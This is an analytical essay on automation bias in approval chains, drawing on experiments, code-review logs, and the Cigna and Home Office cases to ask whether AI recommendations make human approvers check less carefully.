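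Familiarity may reduce this distrust. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, finance managers negotiated over an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted amounts nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI than when it came from a person. But companies that adopt AI may employ different kinds of managers, so experience with AI may not be the cause. Gies Business (2025) reports that what a firm tells auditors about its AI's ability to adapt also affects how much they rely on the AI's estimates.

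### The same mistake from a machine or a colleague

Reviewers may also trust some kinds of AI verdict more than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They had a list showing which of the five answers were right, so they could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers learned that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

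When the mark was too low, teachers' own marks ended up about 1.4 points from the fair one if the low mark supposedly came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points from it if the low mark supposedly came from an AI. The researchers' regression estimated the gap at 22%. When the mark was too high, the source made no clear difference. Teachers rated the AI as less capable and less fair than the colleague but left more of its harsh mark in place, so what people say about an AI doesn't reliably predict whether they will correct it.

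In a sign-off chain, a mark that is too low resembles a wrong rejection. The experiment suggests that a second reviewer may do less to correct the wrong rejection of a sound supplier if it came from an AI than if it came from a colleague. It gives no evidence that she would be more likely to let a bad supplier through. People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

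### Knowing that a recommendation is unfair

Approvers may follow a flawed AI even after being told about the flaw. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose between the two people in each pair. One group had no AI, a second had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

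The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender. Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, and in later interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Some approvers may accept a bad recommendation because they believe their employer wants them to.

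The University of Washington (2025) reports a hiring experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose among candidates without suggestions, but followed severely biased suggestions about 90% of the time. Both experiments measure agreement with the suggestions, not how closely people read the applications.

People may even correct the largest errors least. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which 292 students in Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test, starting from an estimate by a statistical model or by other people that they could adjust. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students had only a short profile of each person, so they may have had no way to recognise a large error. An approver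 who sees only a one-page summary has the same problem.

### Less checking with fewer mistakes

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) recorded all three outcomes and found that they moved in different directions. Three Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They worked first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The AI cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13.

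| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, out of 379 | 72 | 95 |
| Healthy women wrongly recalled, out of 379 | 124 | 53 |
| All mistakes | 196 | 148 |

The radiologists looked for less time, and their decisions moved closer to the AI's. They made fewer mistakes in total but missed 23 more cancers. Whether their decisions became worse depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

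The next table separates what the main experiments found. A dash means that the experiment gives no clear result for that outcome.

| Experiment | Checking | Agreement with the AI | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | – | Higher when rejecting took more work | More wrong figures accepted, but accuracy no lower |
| Dratsch and colleagues | – | High even when the AI was wrong | Much worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones |
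| Kim and colleagues | Less time in every group | Inexperienced readers moved towards false alarms | Inexperienced readers found more aneurysms but took more false alarms seriously |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Less time | Higher | More missed cancers, fewer false alarms |
| Commerford and colleagues | – | Lower than with human specialists | Smaller corrections to a doubtful estimate |
| Goulas and colleagues | – | Higher than with a colleague for harsh marks | Harsh marks further from fair |
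| Gaudeul and colleagues | – | Equal for the fair and unfair AI | Discrimination continued |

Only two of these experiments give evidence that people check less with an AI than without one, and both measured only time, which a useful recommendation should save anyway. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, fact-checkers also spent less time on a case when the AI was confident. The experiments are much better evidence that wrong recommendations can change decisions.

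### Errors in the laboratory and at work

Recommendations are wrong far more often in these experiments than in most workplaces. In the mammography experiment, 30% of recommendations were wrong. The share was 57% among the scored figures in the emissions task, and every teacher in Greece saw a wrong mark. In the effort model, when an AI stops 90% of faulty requests, about one in every 500 requests it approves is faulty. At that rate, only about 8% of participants would see a wrong approval if each reviewed 40 cases, and researchers would need about 500,000 reviews to observe 1,000 responses to wrong approvals.

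Participants notice frequent errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82% of participants who had not been warned said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, and on average they thought about a fifth of it was wrong. Checking is clearly worthwhile at that error rate. A check worth $6 to the finance reviewer when 0.2% of requests are faulty would be worth $600 if 20% were. Laboratory participants may therefore check more than approvers who have seen only good advice for months.

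Radiologists in the Swedish study performed very differently from those who had first read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The original readers detected 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Before the AI was introduced, the study radiologists detected 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how many cancers there were and became more willing to flag a mammogram. The original readers also knew about patients' symptoms and earlier biopsies, and they were different people, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. But the result supports keeping planted errors rare when a company tests its approvers.

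High AI error rates in experiments also make the overall loss of accuracy look larger than it would be at work. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Because 30% of suggestions were wrong, they were right about 62% of the time overall. If only 2% were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, they would still miss most of the AI's errors but would rate about 78% of cases correctly.

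The value of scepticism also depends on how many figures are wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 75% of wrong figures but also rejects 30% of right ones, while a trusting colleague catches 65% and rejects 20%. If four in every seven figures are wrong, as in the emissions task, the sceptic is slightly more accurate, at 73% compared with 71%. If only 2% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is 70% and the colleague's is 80%. The sceptic still catches more wrong figures, but the company has to deal with many more false alarms. Hiring sceptics would make sense for checking large payments to new suppliers, but much less sense for stationery orders.

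Large trials in real workplaces avoid the problem of artificial error rates. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI. The trial compared two whole screening processes, so it does not show how carefully a radiologist looked at any one image. But it shows that a process can find more positive cases with much less human checking, even when fewer than one case in a hundred is positive.

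## Whether approvers check less: records from working approval queues

Workplace records cover approvers doing their own jobs, often for months, with faults as common as in ordinary work. But usually nobody knows which requests were faulty, and the workload, software and quality of requests can all change while approvers are getting used to the AI. A log can therefore show that approvers sign more and write less, but not why.

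### Reviews of code written by AI agents

Software development leaves detailed logs. On the code-hosting site GitHub, someone proposes a change to a program, and a reviewer approves it, asks for revisions or only leaves comments. AI agents now propose many changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They submitted 11,429 reviews in public projects over about seven months of 2025.

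The AI agents in this study produce work rather than advise on whether to approve it. The study shows how people treat an AI's work as they see more of it, but they may treat an AI's assessment of someone else's work differently.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
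| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. The typical reviewer submitted only 17 reviews, so a tenth of their reviews is one or two, and reviewers with many more dominate the totals. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

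If reviewers had become more lenient about everything, they should also have approved more human-written code. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the human-written ones. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' changes about 10 points more often. The comparison covers reviewers as a group because few individuals had reviewed enough code of both kinds.

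This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general, but the agents' code may have improved, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. If 28% of an agent's changes were ready to merge in January and 42% were ready in July, a reviewer who judged every change perfectly would have produced the same rise in approvals. Developers may also have given agents the easier jobs and kept the harder ones, which would make the two approval rates diverge. The agents' changes did not get smaller, which counts against that explanation, although a small change can still be hard to get right.

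Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. They found that approvals rose with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. This would suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than the agents. But a reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are difficult to tell apart within one person's record.

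### Trust, backlog or habit

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserve more trust. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approving. Or they may have got into the habit of approving without looking closely.

Yu and colleagues favour habit over trust in the agents as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review. Reviewers with stable approval rates wrote about as many comments as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly.

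This is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers often comment because they have found something to criticise, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. The two measures are also not independent. A review that only leaves comments does not count as an approval, so a reviewer who switches from commenting to approving will usually raise one figure and lower the other.

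The evidence for a backlog is mixed. The median time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time may have passed before anyone opened the change, so it is a poor measure of how long people spent reading. Longer waits were only weakly associated with approval, possibly by chance.

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so the rise in approvals may be partly or wholly justified. To find out, they would need to compare the share of approved changes that were faulty early and late in the period. A constant share would suggest that reviewers had adjusted sensibly to better agents, while a rising share would mean that the approval step had started to let more faulty changes through.

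### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by changes merged per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

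The company's number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while its number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Changes per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the company relied increasingly on software to review them.

| Share of changes that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
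| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total number of changes grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the first column describes early 2025, then on that scale the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. People commented on more changes than before, but could not keep up with the much faster growth in new code.

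Human review also declined partly because the company began, late in the period, to approve some changes automatically. But even among changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have checked it. She may have found nothing wrong, or the automated reviewer may already have made the comment she would have written. In either case, her approval looks the same in the logs as that of a colleague who clicked "approve" without reading the change.

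One result suggests that reviewers were not especially careless about AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, changes the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that comments on agents' code fell over time, because reviewers can write less about all code while still writing more about the AI's. However, labels were not assigned at random, and by the end about 90% of changes carried one, so the unlabelled changes may have been unusual.

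He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within two weeks. These measures miss faults that nobody noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. They are still better evidence than the number of comments, and they are consistent with the possibility that many of the human reviewers' comments were about things that had little effect on whether the code worked.

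### Workload and recommendations

At this company, workload and automated reviews grew at about the same time. Under the earlier effort model, either could explain why people commented on a smaller share of changes.

With that model's original figures, checking a request with a 1% chance of being faulty is worth $30 to the reviewer and takes $20 worth of her time, so she checks. If her queue doubles, her time is worth more because other work is waiting. The same check might then take $40 worth of her time, so she would stop checking even without AI advice.

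Suppose her queue stays the same but an automated reviewer finds no problems, which lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.5%. The check still costs $20 but is now worth only $15, so she stops checking, this time because the check is worth less.

The approval log looks the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. The company could restore checking in the first case by hiring reviewers or accepting fewer changes, but in the second, extra reviewers would have the same reason she has to skip the check.

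The steady rate of three commented reviews a month fits the workload explanation, since we would expect it from people with a fixed amount of time for detailed review. But the automated reviews reached nearly everyone at once. After the mandate, 82% of changes received one, whether or not the author had used AI that month, so He and colleagues had no comparable group of reviewers who worked without them. A company could separate the effect of automated reviews from that of workload by hiding the automated review for a random selection of changes until the human reviewers had decided. The same people would handle both kinds of change in the same week, so workload could not explain a difference in how they reviewed the two.

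### Bulk denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a sign-off step at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In a process Cigna calls PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", software compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pairing meets Cigna's rules, the company pays the claim automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs off on the denial.

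According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and a former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

A doctor could average 1.2 seconds per claim by looking at every claim for about a second, or by studying one claim in 50 for a full minute and signing the other 49 unread. At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the figure is right, the doctors could have spent a minute each on at most 6,000 claims, or 2% of the total.

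Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) added that the process covers about 50 inexpensive tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and leads to denials of less than 1% of the company's claims. On a separate page about the process, Cigna says it pays 94% of PxDx claims automatically and describes the software as simple code matching, with no algorithm or AI. The case is still relevant to AI recommendations because the software gives an approver a verdict that she can reject. The 94% figure is not evidence of how carefully doctors check claims, because the claims paid automatically never reach a doctor.

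Patients have sued Cigna over the process. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give a corrected one. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Even on that account, it is unclear what the doctors added. Comparing two codes takes a few seconds, but the software had already done it. A doctor would usually have to open the medical record to find out whether a particular patient needed the test. ProPublica describes a case in which Cigna refused a patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test, but an outside doctor who read his record judged the test medically necessary. A doctor who only compares codes cannot catch this kind of mistake, though one case can't show how often the software was wrong.

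The court has not decided what the doctors did. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let some of the patients' legal claims proceed, taking their allegations as true, as courts do at that stage. It also found that the insurance claims of three of the six named patients had not gone through PxDx. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that lawyers were still questioning witnesses that August.

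The Cigna case, an obvious example of rubber-stamping, is weak evidence that recommendations make approvers check less than they used to. According to former executives, Cigna had paid many inexpensive claims because denying one after a full review could cost a few hundred dollars. The doctors therefore had no earlier habit of careful review that the software could weaken.

The Cigna doctors' fast approval of denials looks like part of the design of the PxDx process rather than a result of boredom or misplaced trust. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Those denials made financial sense only if the doctors spent very little time on them, so opening every file would have defeated the purpose of the process. Cigna also sent its doctors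 monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

### The Home Office's one-sided explanations

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in a migrant's case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation and bail conditions, among others.

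Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that these rules and heavy caseloads push officials towards accepting whatever the tool recommends.

The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject, and that IPIC does not make decisions. *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024) reports the government's position that a human remains responsible for each decision. None of this contradicts Privacy International's account, because an official with no target for acceptances may still have a long queue, which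 she can clear faster by accepting recommendations.

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer figures when rejecting took more work, which supports part of the argument. The Home Office rule probably reduces rejections too, mainly when an official has only a mild doubt.

The longer period for changing a rejection may encourage cautious officials to reject, since they can change their minds later. But it could also discourage rejection, because a manager has more time to ask for a different answer, while a mistaken acceptance becomes final sooner.

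A similar rule in ServiceNow's supplier tool requires a reason for the decision that hurts the supplier. With IPIC, an official need not give a reason for accepting an enforcement recommendation, even though accepting it may harm a migrant. If she accepts a recommendation based on an outdated address or the wrong immigration status, the file may not show whether she checked.

The documents that Privacy International describes show how the tool is set up, but not how officials behave. Experienced caseworkers could help test that by re-examining a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the tool's advice. The Home Office could also require officials in some offices to give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, and compare the results with those from other offices.

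### Access reviews and invoices

The records described above concern code, insurance claims and immigration cases. Their lessons apply only partly to two very common company approvals that they do not cover, access reviews and invoice or expense approvals. In an access review, a manager confirms which permissions each employee should keep, and software may recommend keeping or removing each one. In invoice or expense approval, a manager confirms a payment that software may already have compared with an order or the company's spending rules.

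A fast decision is a less reliable sign of careless checking in an access review than in a code review. A reviewer has to read new code to know whether it works, but a manager may already know that an employee left the payroll team last month, so she could make the right decision in two seconds. A decision that fast would be worrying if she had never met the employee or if the permission's name meant nothing to her.

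Wrongly keeping a permission also tends to cause the manager less trouble than wrongly removing one. Someone who loses a permission they need will probably complain the same day, while an unneeded permission causes no problem until someone misuses it. A high rate of agreement with advice to keep permissions would therefore be hard to interpret, because the manager might have kept them without the advice.

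However, companies can sometimes find errors in these queues without planting any. For example, personnel records show who has changed jobs and may no longer need a permission. Suppose 40 permissions belonged to people who no longer needed them, the software recommended keeping all 40, and managers removed 6. The managers' catch rate for these errors would be 15%. For invoices, an auditor could count the duplicate payments found at the end of the year and the duplicates that approvers had stopped.

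To measure the recommendation's effect, the company would also need the catch rate of managers who worked without one. If that rate was also 15%, the managers may simply not have known what their staff were using.

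## Whether later stages catch what earlier ones miss

Organisations often add another approver after a faulty request gets through. Amazon appeared to do this in March 2026, when its shopping site failed several times in one week. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve changes they had made with AI. The story, which Ars Technica also ran as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), quoted an internal note that named AI-assisted changes as one factor in a "trend of incidents". Amazon already reviewed code, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, so the rule would have added a further approval for AI-assisted changes.

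Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public statement, it also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, contrasted these denials with a promise in internal documents of "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes extra approvals on about 335 systems for 90 days, and NDTV, citing Business Insider, mentions two reviews before each deployment. If these reports are right, Amazon added approvers for changes to critical systems in general, not specifically for AI-assisted changes.

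An extra approver might not have prevented the incident that involved AI. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have known better, but she could easily have approved the mistake if she had asked the same tool or read the same wiki. In other failures, a rule that two people must authorise each change was missing or bypassed, according to an extract in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. Enforcing that rule would address those failures more directly than adding a third signature. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless advises companies to require senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect critical parts of the business.

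### What each approver adds

Suppose 200 of 10,000 supplier requests are faulty, and three approvers check every request for the same faults. Each of them catches 60% of the faulty requests that reach her, and a miss by one approver says nothing about whether the next will miss the same fault. The first approver lets 80 faulty requests through, the second lets through 32 of those, and the third lets through 12.8 on average. In general, if *N* faulty requests reach the first approver, *c* is each approver's catch rate and *k* is the number of approvers, then

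faulty requests approved = *N* × (1 − *c*)^*k*

Now the company adds an AI that stops 180 of the 200 faulty requests and no sound ones. Only 20 faulty requests reach the approvers, but the approvers may check less than before.

| Situation | Each approver's catch rate | Faulty requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 12.8 |
| AI, and approvers check as before | 60% | 1.3 |
| AI, and approvers check much less | 20% | 10.2 |
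| AI, and approvers hardly check | 10% | 14.6 |
| AI, and later approvers copy the first | 20% for the first | 16 |

With catch rates of 10%, the company approves more faulty requests than it did without the AI. It breaks even when 20 × (1 − *c*)³ = 12.8, a catch rate of about 14%. Approvers who used to catch 60% of faulty requests would therefore have to see their catch rate fall by more than three-quarters before the AI increased the number approved.

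The break-even rate depends heavily on the number of approvers. With only one or two, the AI would be an improvement even if they stopped checking, because at most 20 faulty requests can get through now, compared with 80 for one approver and 32 for two before the AI. With five independent approvers, the break-even rate rises to about 37%. Less thorough checking would therefore do the most harm at a company with many careful approvers.

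If the second and third approvers simply accept whatever the first accepts, they catch no further errors, and 16 of the 20 faulty requests pass. But the approvers may have copied each other before the company bought the AI. In that case, 80 faulty requests would have passed without it, so a fall to 16 would be a large improvement. To judge whether the AI has harmed the chain, the company needs to know how independent its approvers were beforehand.

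A low catch rate after the AI arrives doesn't prove that the approvers have become careless, either. The 20 faults that the AI misses may be hard for anyone to catch. Suppose each approver has always caught only 10% of those 20 and about 66% of the other 180, or about 60% overall. About 22 faulty requests would get past all three approvers without the AI and 14.6 with it, so the company is better off with the AI. But the approvers' measured catch rate falls from 60% to 10%, even though none of them has changed how she works.

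### How approvers come to fail together

Multiplying the approvers' miss rates gives the chance that a fault gets past all of them only if they miss faults independently. An AI recommendation that they all see can lead them to miss the same faults, even if none of them sees what the others decided.

Suppose the three approvers at the payroll company all read the same AI summary of each supplier's file. For 10 of the 20 remaining faulty requests, the summary leaves out the one fact that would reveal the fault, so nobody catches them. For the other 10, the summary includes the fact, and each approver has a 40% chance of noticing it. Each approver's average catch rate is still 20%, but 12.2 faulty requests now pass instead of 10.2. Adding approvers could not bring this number below 10, because they would all read the same incomplete summary.

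Earlier approvals can also make a request look safer than it is. When a request reaches the procurement director, she may see an "approve" from the AI and green ticks from two earlier approvers. About 1 in 490 requests that the AI approves is faulty. If each earlier approver independently caught 60% of the faulty ones, only about 1 in 3,100 requests that reach the director would be faulty. If they merely accepted the AI's verdict, the rate would still be 1 in 490. In that case, a director who treats the ticks as independent checks would underestimate the risk about sixfold, so under the effort model, checking would seem even less worthwhile to her.

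The third way for approvers to fail together is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. An approver may check less because someone has already looked at the file, someone else will look later, or nobody will be able to tell whose fault a mistake was. This can happen even if the approver doesn't trust the AI at all.

### Pairs who watch the same system

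Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have run a series of experiments on whether two checkers do better than one. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and participants had to open two readings to verify a diagnosis. Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

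People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner verified 85. Together, two partners covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. The gap between people with partners and people working alone widened over the 48-minute session, as those with partners checked slightly less and those alone slightly more. The system made no errors during this experiment, so the results don't measure how many faults the reduced checking would have let through.

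In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants who shared the monitoring task and expected only their team's performance to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than participants working alone. Their combined result was no better than that of one person working alone. This loss did not occur among pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance.

A 25% drop in each person's detection rate wouldn't normally cancel out the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone catches 60% of failures, two partners who each catch 45% would together catch about 70%, as long as their misses are independent. The benefit disappears only when someone working alone catches about 89%. So either the people working alone in Cymek's experiments were very good, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest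 gain.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) also found no benefit from a second person in aviation tasks. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its directives when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the errors of following wrong directives but not the missed events.

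In a related experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students working alone on a simple flight simulation missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that their aid failed to announce. Students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same 6, although they did worse across all 100 events. If two people each missed events at the aided students' rate, independently of each other, they would both miss only about one of the 6. So if crews really do no better than individuals at such error rates, their members must be missing the same events.

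It is unclear why the crews made mistakes because, as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out, the study did not measure how much each member monitored the system. The members may have relied on each other, or each may have relied on the aid and made the same mistake separately. Making a company's approvers individually answerable might help in the first case, but would do less in the second if both approvers believe the aid is right.

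### One checker after another

The partners in these experiments worked at the same time, but most approvers work in turn and can often see what earlier approvers decided. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in two experiments, which Cymek (2024) summarises in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other jobs.

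In one experiment, the second checker could not see the first checker's conclusions, and neither checker made less effort than people working alone. In the other, the second checker saw the conclusions of a partner who was almost always right. These second checkers verified far less than people working alone and found fewer of the defects. They did not use the time they saved to do their other tasks better. First checkers kept up their effort even though they knew someone would check after them.

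In both experiments, two checkers working under open review found more defects than one person working alone. But the second check added less than it would have if the second checker had worked as hard as the first.

In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants' only task was to search for rare targets in images resembling mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs. When the review was blind, there was again no sign of social loafing. When the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time searching, found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. But the marks had already shown them where many of the targets were, so the similar total doesn't prove that they searched the rest of the image equally well. As in the earlier experiments, pairs found more targets than individuals.

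Hospital nurses often double-check medicines, but the second check is rarely independent, even where the rules require it to be. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, describes an observational study in which nurses carried out the required double checks more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's check, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

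*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports on children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. The observers called the second check "performative at best". The nurses had understandable reasons, since they were short of time and staff and many of the medicines were familiar. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who renews the same supplier every year might reason the same way. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most of the studies had not established whether the second checks were independent.

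### Following a robot

In the Berlin experiment closest to a sign-off chain with AI, a machine did the first check. For *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for scratches, soldering faults and damaged parts in 320 images of circuit boards. The researchers blurred each image except for a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so they could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long.

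One group of students worked alone. The other saw each board after a robot arm had apparently inspected it and marked the defects in red. The researchers staged the inspections, but they demonstrated the robot to the students and let them hear it moving while they worked. Its marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

| | Working alone | After the robot |
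|---|---|---|
| Found, of the five defects the robot missed | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Missed, of the five | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Area of the boards searched | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Time spent searching | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The students who followed the robot missed about twice as many of these defects, although they moved the window over nearly the whole board and took as long as the others. Both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If approvers do the same, a log of which documents they opened and how long they spent would not reveal the problem.

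The result is somewhat uncertain. Only 42 students remained in the analysis, and each had just five chances to catch a fault the robot had missed. The published p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for worse performance after a robot. That choice is defensible because the researchers had registered their prediction in advance, but a two-sided test on the same data would give about 0.07.

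The loss was also small compared with the robot's contribution. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly. If the students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the remaining five, a student and the robot together caught about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for a student alone.

The same proportional loss, from 4.2 to 3.3, would reduce the payroll company's catch rate from 60% to about 47%, which is still far above its break-even point. Three independent approvers would then let through about 3 of the 20 faulty requests, compared with 12.8 of 200 without the AI. Even if the second and third approvers copied the first, fewer than 11 would pass. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it can't rule out a much larger decline over months of good recommendations, but nothing in it suggests the AI would make the chain as a whole worse.

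### The Strasbourg mammograms

Second checkers are not always less careful when a machine goes first. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with radiologists at a hospital in Strasbourg. The study covered 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each read the mammograms first and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with the first reader's marks visible. They could accept, dismiss or add marks, and their decision was final.

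For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose which cases came from the AI and which from a radiologist, and whether to reveal the source. The marks from both looked the same. The table counts each breast separately.

| | AI's first reading | Final decision after the AI | Radiologists' first reading | Final decision after a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
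| Cancers found | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
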